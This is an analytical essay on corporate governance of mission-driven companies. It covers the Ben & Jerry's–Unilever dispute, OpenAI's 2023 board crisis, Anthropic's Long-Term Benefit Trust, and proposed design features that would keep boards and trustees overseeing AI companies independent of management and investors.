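Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period around the announcement. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so a 6 percent fall would come to $9 billion. The dispute probably explains only a small part of the loss. They acknowledge that Unilever also published disappointing results at about that time. The Business Insider article they cite for the fall appeared on 22 July, three days after the announcement, under a headline that attributed the fall to rising commodity prices.

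Gioino gives larger figures without a source: losses of 8 percent in the first week, more than a fifth over six months, and $20 billion to $26 billion in total. The six-month figure is even harder to interpret because the period runs into January 2022, when Unilever's failed bid for part of the drug company GSK upset investors. She also puts the state pension funds' sales at almost $1 billion, which is less than 1 percent of Unilever's value, and other investors could buy what the funds sold. A better estimate would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies in the days before the results, but the paper doesn't attempt one.

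Its argument doesn't depend on the $10 billion. The directors put Unilever through lawsuits, investigations and a political fight over a licence in one small market, while risking little of their own money. For more than four years, Unilever acted as if it couldn't remove them.

### Did the guardians defeat their own mission?

The directors wanted to end certain sales but instead made them permanent. Zinger, however, had been selling ice cream there for about thirty years and presumably would have continued if the board had done nothing. The board lost the chance to refuse him a licence later and got very little in return, since Zinger received no rights to the English version of the brand. Losing the board seats probably hurt the mission more, because the independent directors could no longer defend the rest of it.

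Fried and Reiter interpret OpenAI's 2023 crisis the same way. In their account, the board dismissed Altman partly over safety, and the dismissal almost wiped out the investors and may have left the company less safe. They acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives, as WilmerHale concluded in its review. The investors had no lasting loss once the share sale went ahead. Altman returned to the position he would have held without the dismissal, so the damage to the mission consists of the lost board seats and any departures the crisis caused.

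In both cases the directors hurt or endangered investors by using a power they had, but they failed at their mission because they lacked other powers. They could not stop Unilever from giving away the Israeli business or OpenAI's staff from leaving for Microsoft. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, treats Ben & Jerry's as exposed to an unchecked parent and argues that parents should owe such subsidiaries duties like a trustee's. *Response* (2025), a contribution to a debate about nonprofit control, uses OpenAI as an example of investors' pressure compromising a mission. Neither paper was answering Fried and Reiter, but both would support giving mission directors more protection. The facts of the two cases fit that remedy as well as Fried and Reiter's.

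### An override in investors' hands

The paper's preferred solution is a "kill switch" that would let a large majority of investors end the arrangement. According to the paper, the switch would probably work mainly as a threat. Trustees could still push a company towards caution, but "they can't go too far", as Fried told Gioino. OpenAI's investors have a much weaker power. Holders of two-thirds of the shares the Foundation doesn't own can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any year, but the Foundation can immediately appoint anyone it likes in their place.

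The paper uses Anthropic's Trust as its model, but it describes the rules from before the company's stock-market listing. The listing seems to have moved the power to override the Trust from investors to founders and employees.

A trust that retreats whenever investors object may add very little, since investors don't need overruling when they agree. Fried and Reiter concede that a switch makes it more likely that trustees will do too little. Whether it is worth having depends on how often the enforcer is right and how well investors can tell. Let w be the fraction of disputes in which the enforcer is right to block something, H the average harm that a justified block prevents, and C the cost of an unjustified one. Let a be the chance that investors overrule a justified block, and b the chance that they overrule an unjustified one. The switch does more good than harm if

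(1 − w) × b × C > w × a × H

Suppose the enforcer is right in one dispute out of five, an unjustified block costs $10 billion, and investors overrule 90 percent of unjustified blocks. The switch then saves an average of $7.2 billion per dispute. If investors overrule only 1 percent of justified blocks, the switch is worth having unless H, the harm a justified block prevents, exceeds $3.6 trillion. If they overrule 30 percent, the limit drops to $120 billion. Blocking a licence to sell ice cream could not prevent harm on either scale, but blocking an AI model that would have helped someone start a pandemic might.

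The paper in effect assumes that a is close to zero, arguing that investors are unlikely to use the switch when humanity really is at risk and may also fear public criticism or government intervention. But real disputes will usually be about probabilities. A release might earn investors $20 billion and have a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected damage of $100 billion. If investors bear a tenth of that, they expect to lose $10 billion and gain $20 billion, so they will want the release even if they are well informed and sensible.

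Fried and Reiter have a good reason to think H is smaller than it looks. If one company holds back a dangerous product, its competitors may release something similar and its engineers may take the project elsewhere, so a block would only delay the danger. They may well be right while several laboratories are at about the same level. But their argument weakens the case for any mission enforcer at a single company, including one that investors can dismiss.

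Three companies are also a very small sample. The paper doesn't claim that such boards will always fail, and nobody could estimate a failure rate from two crises. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic if its structure works for 10 or 15 years. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its dispute became public, so Anthropic's few quiet years are almost no evidence of whether the switch works.

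Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, without saying which dispute. The paper also calls Mittal "anti-Israel", and its speculation about the directors' motives deserves some caution. But its account of the merger terms is based on the contracts.

### Judges other than shareholders

The paper uses "accountability" to mean investors' power to replace the people in charge. Someone other than investors could judge an enforcer, as an arbitrator once did at Ben & Jerry's. Under the 2022 settlement, Mittal could choose charities to receive Unilever's money, and Unilever could refuse only on reasonable grounds. She chose two groups that supported boycotting Israel, and Unilever refused. In March 2024 the arbitrator found the refusal reasonable, but the directors kept their seats.

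A court might also have decided whether the board had the right to end Zinger's licence. Fried and Reiter think the board had no such right, because the company's historical mission concerned things like sustainable farming and philanthropy, and its articles called that mission "nonpartisan". But the merger terms gave the board a say over trademark licences that threatened the brand. A judge could settle the question without considering whether shareholders liked the board's decision.

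Who imposes a limit on an enforcer matters a good deal. Magnum's nine-year rule for directors is close to the ten-year limit that Hershey's trustees accepted in an agreement with Pennsylvania's attorney general. But Magnum was the company the directors were supposed to check, and it applied the rule while they were still suing its former parent.

Public enforcers also have weaknesses. The paper doubts that attorneys general have the will, means or political influence to supervise OpenAI well. Courts are slow, as the directors found when they sued after Unilever had transferred the Israeli business. Like Denmark's foundation authority, a judge could stop a board from exceeding its mandate but would let many honest misjudgments stand.

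Investors who cannot dissolve a company's trust still have some protection, because they can decline to buy the shares or pay less for them. Before 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm warned investors that it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation". The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burned billions of dollars. A company in that position has to care what investors think.

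Fried and Reiter write that they don't know whether society is better off with directors at OpenAI whom investors can't remove. They claim only that such directors are a risk to investors and possibly to the mission, which someone who wants a strongly protected enforcer can accept. The two sides differ over who should decide when an enforcer and the investors disagree. Fried and Reiter trust a large majority of investors to recognize an unreasonable enforcer, while the other side wants the decision made by a court or public official with nothing to gain from the release.

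The amount of harm a block could prevent also matters. If the enforcer is wrong four times out of five and each mistake costs $10 billion, the one justified block has to prevent more than $40 billion of harm to make up for the other four. A block in a dispute over ice cream is very unlikely to prevent that much, but blocking a dangerous AI model that no competitor could match might prevent far more.

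## Design features that keep enforcers independent

Legal design can protect an enforcer who wants to act, but it can't create that motivation. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a class on corporate law and AI, observes that a company's legal form gives its leaders more freedom to choose but "never guarantees the choice". The features below would help directors and trustees who are willing to oppose a chief executive but have too much to lose. Most of them would require the company to spend some money, give up some secrecy or move more slowly.

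### Who picks the enforcers

The OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, so the influence of whoever chose the first members can last for decades. A trust could make its members less dependent on the company for their seats by filling each vacancy from a shortlist drawn up by outsiders, such as a science academy, a consumer organization and an association of safety researchers, with no say for the chief executive. The main danger is that AI companies also fund research, so a nominating body could become financially dependent on the company too. The trust agreement could exclude any body that takes the company's money, but that would leave fewer qualified people to nominate candidates.

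When Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) emphasized that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a trustee may still want another term. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that Anthropic's one-year terms leave trustees little time to become loyal to management or to start feeling responsible for the company, as the directors of successful foundations do. A single six-year term would give them time to develop that sense of responsibility without the hope of reappointment. A two-year ban on working for the company afterwards would deal with the hope of a job there, although some good candidates would refuse to serve under those conditions.

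Enforcers also need a rule for filling empty seats. Kingston, who teaches business ethics, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elects a majority of Anthropic's board, because Jay Kreps's resignation had left one of its seats empty. If the outside nominators could fill any seat left empty for 90 days, neither delay nor neglect would shift power to management.

Separate boards keep an enforcer from supervising itself. Danish companies did best when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. To meet that standard, seven of the nine people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards would have to leave one. The Foundation's directors would then know less about the business. A non-voting observer can help with this, and Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano already attends the Group's board meetings in that role. He can learn what the directors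 know without sharing responsibility for their decisions. But executives can avoid an inconvenient observer by settling matters before the meeting.

### Money, staff and lawyers

An enforcer that has to ask the company for its budget will hesitate to spend it on a dispute with the company. An endowment, a sum the company hands over once and can't take back, would solve this. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so a $200 million endowment would take about 0.15 percent of that. If the Trust spent 4 percent of the endowment a year, it would have $8 million, enough for eight engineers at $600,000 each, with $3.2 million left for lawyers and outside tests.

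OpenAI's Foundation doesn't need a gift to fund its oversight. If it sold 1 percent of its stake of nearly $200 billion and spent 4 percent of the proceeds annually, it would have about $80 million a year. It should hold this money in assets other than OpenAI shares, so that its budget doesn't shrink when its decisions lower the share price.

An enforcer's engineers could rerun the most important safety tests, and its lawyers should come from a firm that does no work for the company. The company would have to trust more people with its secrets, which probably matters more to it than the expense. The enforcer's staff may also adopt the views of the company's managers, or hope to join an AI lab that pays several times as much. Fixed terms would limit this, but the enforcer would lose knowledge it had paid to acquire whenever someone left. A permanent endowment helps keep an enforcer independent,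 but it also protects one that does nothing.

### Information that doesn't pass through the chief executive

Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to ask for information, but it helps only if they know what to ask for, so automatic delivery works better. If all of OpenAI's directors had received the minutes of its joint safety committee on the day of each meeting, they would not have had to rely on Sam Altman's word for how many GPT-4 enhancements the committee had approved. The same rule could cover test results, security incidents and any exception to the company's safety policy. If a company refuses a request on grounds of confidentiality, as Anthropic may, an arbitrator allowed to see the material could rule within five days.

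Executives have reason to tell a strict board less, so it tends to be less informed. Automatically sending the board documents such as minutes reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because people who know the board will read the minutes may write shorter ones.

A channel for employees to report concerns to the enforcer can reveal what meeting minutes leave out. The enforcer's lawyers should run it, because a hotline that reports to the company's legal department can expose the caller. The endowment could also pay the legal costs of employees who face retaliation for speaking up. Companies would reasonably worry about leaked secrets and personal grudges, and someone would have to check every allegation. The channel is weakest in the most important cases. If only six people worked on a test, management could guess who had complained, and all six probably hold shares that would lose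 value if the complaint delayed a product.

### Powers smaller than dismissal

In 2023, OpenAI's directors acted as if their only serious power was to dismiss the chief executive. Suppose a chief executive's unchecked misconduct would do 50 units of harm to the mission, and dismissing him would do 30 through lost staff and disruption. The board should dismiss him only if it thinks the chance of misconduct is above 60 percent (30/50). Now suppose the board can also delay a single model for two months, which would do 2 units of harm, and that releasing the model would do 10 if it proved dangerous. The delay is worth ordering if the chance of danger is above 20 percent (2/10). A board with both powers can act on much weaker evidence and use the two months to look for better evidence.

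An enforcer would have several powers of increasing severity. It could require a written answer by a fixed date, order an outside audit at the company's expense, delay a release or a training run, or veto one. As a last resort, it could dismiss a chief executive who ignored these measures. The powers short of dismissal make the enforcer less dependent on the staff, because few engineers would resign over an audit. Using them also creates a record, so employees who hear of a dismissal would already know about the refused request and the failed audit that led to it.

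An enforcer has a stronger position when a model cannot be released without its approval than when the release goes ahead unless it objects. Management that needs approval has a reason to send documents early and make them clear, while management that only has to avoid an objection gains by sending them late. Requiring approval would let a slow or timid enforcer hold up harmless products, but a 30-day deadline for a reasoned refusal would limit the delay.

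OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has most of these powers, but its authority needs to clearly cover training and internal testing, because an unreleased model can also do damage. Anthropic's trustees can only choose directors. Giving them the power to delay a model by 60 days shouldn't shock investors. According to NDTV Profit, the company has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

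Small powers can also become an excuse for not using larger ones. A committee that has ordered several audits may feel it has done its job, and a company can divide a risky launch into stages that each look too minor to stop.

### A successor and a statement of reasons

A board that may have to dismiss a chief executive should know who would take over the next morning, and that person should have agreed in writing to defend the decision. The board also needs a statement with a few examples checked by its lawyers, and a plan for speaking to staff and major customers on the first day. This preparation reduces the number of people who leave, and that number determines whether a dismissal helps the mission.

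It is hard for a board to line up a chief executive's successor in secret. An internal candidate must keep working for the person she may replace, and a chief executive who learns of the plan will see her as a rival. Boards can make the planning less alarming by reviewing emergency succession every year, as many do in case of illness. The plan can still fail if the successor changes her mind, as Mira Murati did at OpenAI, so the board needs a second candidate. Publishing the reasons for a dismissal also risks a defamation suit, which is a good reason to check them first but not to withhold them.

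Enforcers also need to explain their routine decisions publicly. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because "they're not required to make very much public". Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with two pages of commentary by the trustees. That is better than nothing, but the company wrote the rest of the report and publishes it. If the trustees had their own website, they could say when they had asked for a delay and whether they had got it.

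### What partners and staff stand to gain

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI companies were wrong to focus their defences on shareholders, because the pressure at OpenAI came from employees and suppliers who hold equity and whom the company can't do without. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". Besides selling or voting their shares, as ordinary shareholders can, they can leave or stop supplying the company.

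A company could ask its partners to agree not to hire a dismissed executive's team. But American antitrust authorities treat a bare no-hire agreement between rivals as a possible crime, and California courts are hostile to contracts that limit where people may work. A clause attached to a real partnership would be more likely to hold up in court, but might still fail. It would also hurt engineers who had done nothing wrong.

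A licence could restrict the technology rather than the people, by barring any unit led by an executive the board has dismissed from using the company's models for a year. In 2023, Microsoft could offer Altman's team a quicker start than a new company could, partly because it had the right to use GPT-4. Such a clause would have removed that advantage. The contract should also oblige the partner to keep supplying computing power through a change of leadership. Altman had once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. The partner would want a better price for accepting these terms, and the company would have to enforce them against a supplier it needs. The terms also wouldn't bind companies that hadn't signed them.

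When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, employees stood to lose a planned share sale because buyers could withdraw. A company could instead require buyers to put the money in escrow and complete the purchase whoever is in charge. If buyers see a 5 percent chance of a dismissal that would cut the value of the shares by 40 percent, they should offer 2 percent less. On a $1 billion sale that is $20 million, a low price for the protection. Escrow wouldn't protect staff from a fall in the value of the shares they keep, and buyers may refuse the terms if a dismissal already looks likely.

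*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests linking share awards to safety. Suppose an engineer will receive 1,300 shares after three years if the company meets its safety goals, and 700 if it doesn't. At $500 a share, the difference is $300,000. A risky release that raised the share price by 10 percent would gain her only $65,000 if the company still met its goals, so she would have good reason to support a delay.

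The chapter finds several weaknesses in its own proposal. Safety is hard to measure, and research on similar awards for environmental and social goals found that companies set targets executives nearly always reach. The chapter therefore prefers an outside referee, such as Anthropic's Trust, to a board that may have drifted. Some dangers will also appear only after the three years are over. An engineer who loses $300,000 when somebody reports an accident has a reason to hide accidents, which would undermine the employee channel.

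Paying staff in cash would avoid giving them such a large stake, and according to the chapter, salaried employees would probably prefer a stable company to a risky one. Start-ups usually can't afford this. The chapter considers raising the money through bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, or through cheap loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission, but suggests that too few investors would provide the money. Both are also flawed because the lenders profit when someone decides that the company has failed. Anthropic now has the cash to pay higher salaries without such loans, but competitors could still attract its staff by offering shares that might multiply in value.

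### Rules the company can't quietly rewrite

Publishing Anthropic's trust agreement would take little effort and would let the trustees ask outsiders for help if the company broke it. Readers will want to know who can amend it and how many of them must agree.

High voting thresholds help little if the voters are the people the enforcer should restrain, as the letter from OpenAI's staff suggests. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose work the *Harvard Law Review* chapter builds on, suggest that founders use special voting shares, among other devices, to protect a company's values. Such shares take power from shareholders and can give it to the founders, as at Anthropic. Requiring the consent of an outsider, such as a court or a public authority, would be safer.

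A waiting period would also help. If an amendment took effect a year after the vote, the founders couldn't use it to save the release they were angry about, and some employees would have changed their minds. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's Trust already has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow duties. That trustee could also publish every proposed amendment on the day it arrives.

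This independence also makes mistakes last longer, which is why Fried and Reiter argue for an override. A company facing a reckless trustee would have to wait out the year or go to court. In a filing, Anthropic defends the provisions under which the Trust can lose its share as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", The Standard reports. But circumstances in AI always change, and a promise that gives way whenever they do does not bind the company.

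### Someone outside who can sue

A public enforcer doesn't need the company's money, board seats or staff, but it does need information from the company. Anthropic could add an outside enforcer without a new law. Under Delaware law, the creator of a purpose trust appoints someone to enforce it, and a court does so if the creator doesn't. Anthropic chose itself and its large, long-standing stockholders, who have little reason to sue lax trustees. The trust agreement could also name a nonprofit that holds no Anthropic shares and let it sue over a short list of breaches.

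A list of specific promises matters because courts have trouble enforcing broad purposes. Variant's *AI Governance*, a post on an investment firm's site, notes that Delaware checks only whether directors considered the public benefit, and that some companies define it very loosely. The software company Veeva, for example, promises to make the industries it serves "more productive". A judge could more easily enforce a promise to complete outside testing before every major release. But specific promises go out of date quickly, and a company could keep each one while ignoring dangers the list leaves out.

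Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, thinks company governance can help only for a while. In a 2023 essay quoted in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, he compares AI with nuclear weapons and biological hazards, which the law subjects to extraordinary controls, and concludes that government should "quickly recognize its inevitable role in AI safety". Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, likewise argues in part of a law review article that outside regulation remains important and that letting corporations undermine it is dangerous. Unlike a trust, regulation also applies to a company's competitors. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down on its own.

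A public body can still make mistakes, act slowly, bend to local politics or agree to loosen the rules. Fried thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen them, and told Fortune that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

### What each has in late 2026

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Danish foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders choose the enforcers | No, the Foundation's board elects its members | No, trustees elect successors after consulting the company | Mostly no, though employees may elect some directors |
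| Separate boards | Two of eleven Foundation directors are not on the Group's board | Yes, no trustee is a director | Varies, with complete overlap in 39 percent of cases studied |
| Own money and staff | Ample money, but no known full-time oversight staff | A right to request resources, no known endowment | Own money, and a full-time chief executive at about a third |
| Information | Committee chair receives the Group's board papers, and staff have a hotline | A broad right to ask, with exceptions | Often through shared directors |
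| Graded powers | Yes, the safety committee can require changes or halt a release | No, trustees only elect and remove directors | Mainly replacing the company's directors |
| Prepared successor or regular public reasons | None known | Trustees' commentary in the company's annual report | None known |
| Terms that discourage a walkout | None known | None known | Rarely needed |
| Published rules that are hard to change | Agreement with California is public, and both sides must consent to changes | Trust agreement secret in early October, and founders and employees can together overrule the Trust | A public authority must approve changes to the charter |
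| Public enforcer | Two state attorneys general | None for the Trust | Yes, but it checks only legality |

Anthropic keeps its overseers more separate from the people they oversee, but OpenAI gives its overseers better powers. One company could do both. OpenAI's safety committee would be considerably stronger if most of the Foundation's directors did not also sit on the Group's board, and so would Anthropic's trustees if they could delay a model's release themselves.

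### November 2023 with three features added

Suppose the people and the share sale at OpenAI in the autumn of 2023 had been the same, but the board had been able to order audits, delay releases, and prepare a successor and a public statement in advance. Suppose also that Microsoft's licence had barred it from using OpenAI's models in any unit led by a dismissed executive.

OpenAI's three outside directors could have responded to Ilya Sutskever's complaints in October 2023 by ordering an audit of the company's safety reviews instead of collecting screenshots. The safety committee's records would probably have shown within weeks whether it had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements and whether GPT-4 Turbo had needed a review. The directors would then have had a verified finding, or would have known that a claim was wrong. If the records were bad enough, they could have held back a model until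 the committee had examined it, and hardly anyone would have resigned over that.

Altman would learn of the audit, however, which is what Sutskever feared. Removing Helen Toner from the board required four of the six votes. Altman and Greg Brockman had two, and Sutskever had supported her removal at one point, so they might have needed only one more. The directors could therefore have lost their majority before the audit was finished.

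If the directors had still decided to dismiss Altman, they would have published two or three checked examples at noon on Friday, and a successor committed to the decision would have spoken to the staff that afternoon. Sutskever would have been more likely to stand by the decision. Brockman and the three researchers who resigned that day would probably have left anyway.

Nadella could still have offered everyone a job on Monday, but Altman's new team would have had to work without GPT-4. More of the people who left would have scattered among other companies. In the earlier example, that halves the loss to the mission from a complete walkout, from 100 to 50, and doubles the share of staff the board can tolerate losing, from 20 percent (about 154 people) to 40 percent (about 308). Nobody can say whether fewer than 308 would have left, but that is much easier to believe without the offer of the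 same work at the same pay.

The share sale would have been just as much at risk, because none of the three features protects it. Investors would have pressed for Altman's return, and he could have raised money for a new company within days. The staff would still have liked him, perhaps even after being told that he had misled his directors. The directors could still have lost, though they would have been better placed to refuse a settlement that removed three of them from the board.

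In 2023, a majority of the board could have hired investigators and lined up a successor under its existing rules, without anyone else's permission. Only the licence required another party's agreement, and Microsoft, which was supplying the money and the computers, would have had little reason to give it.
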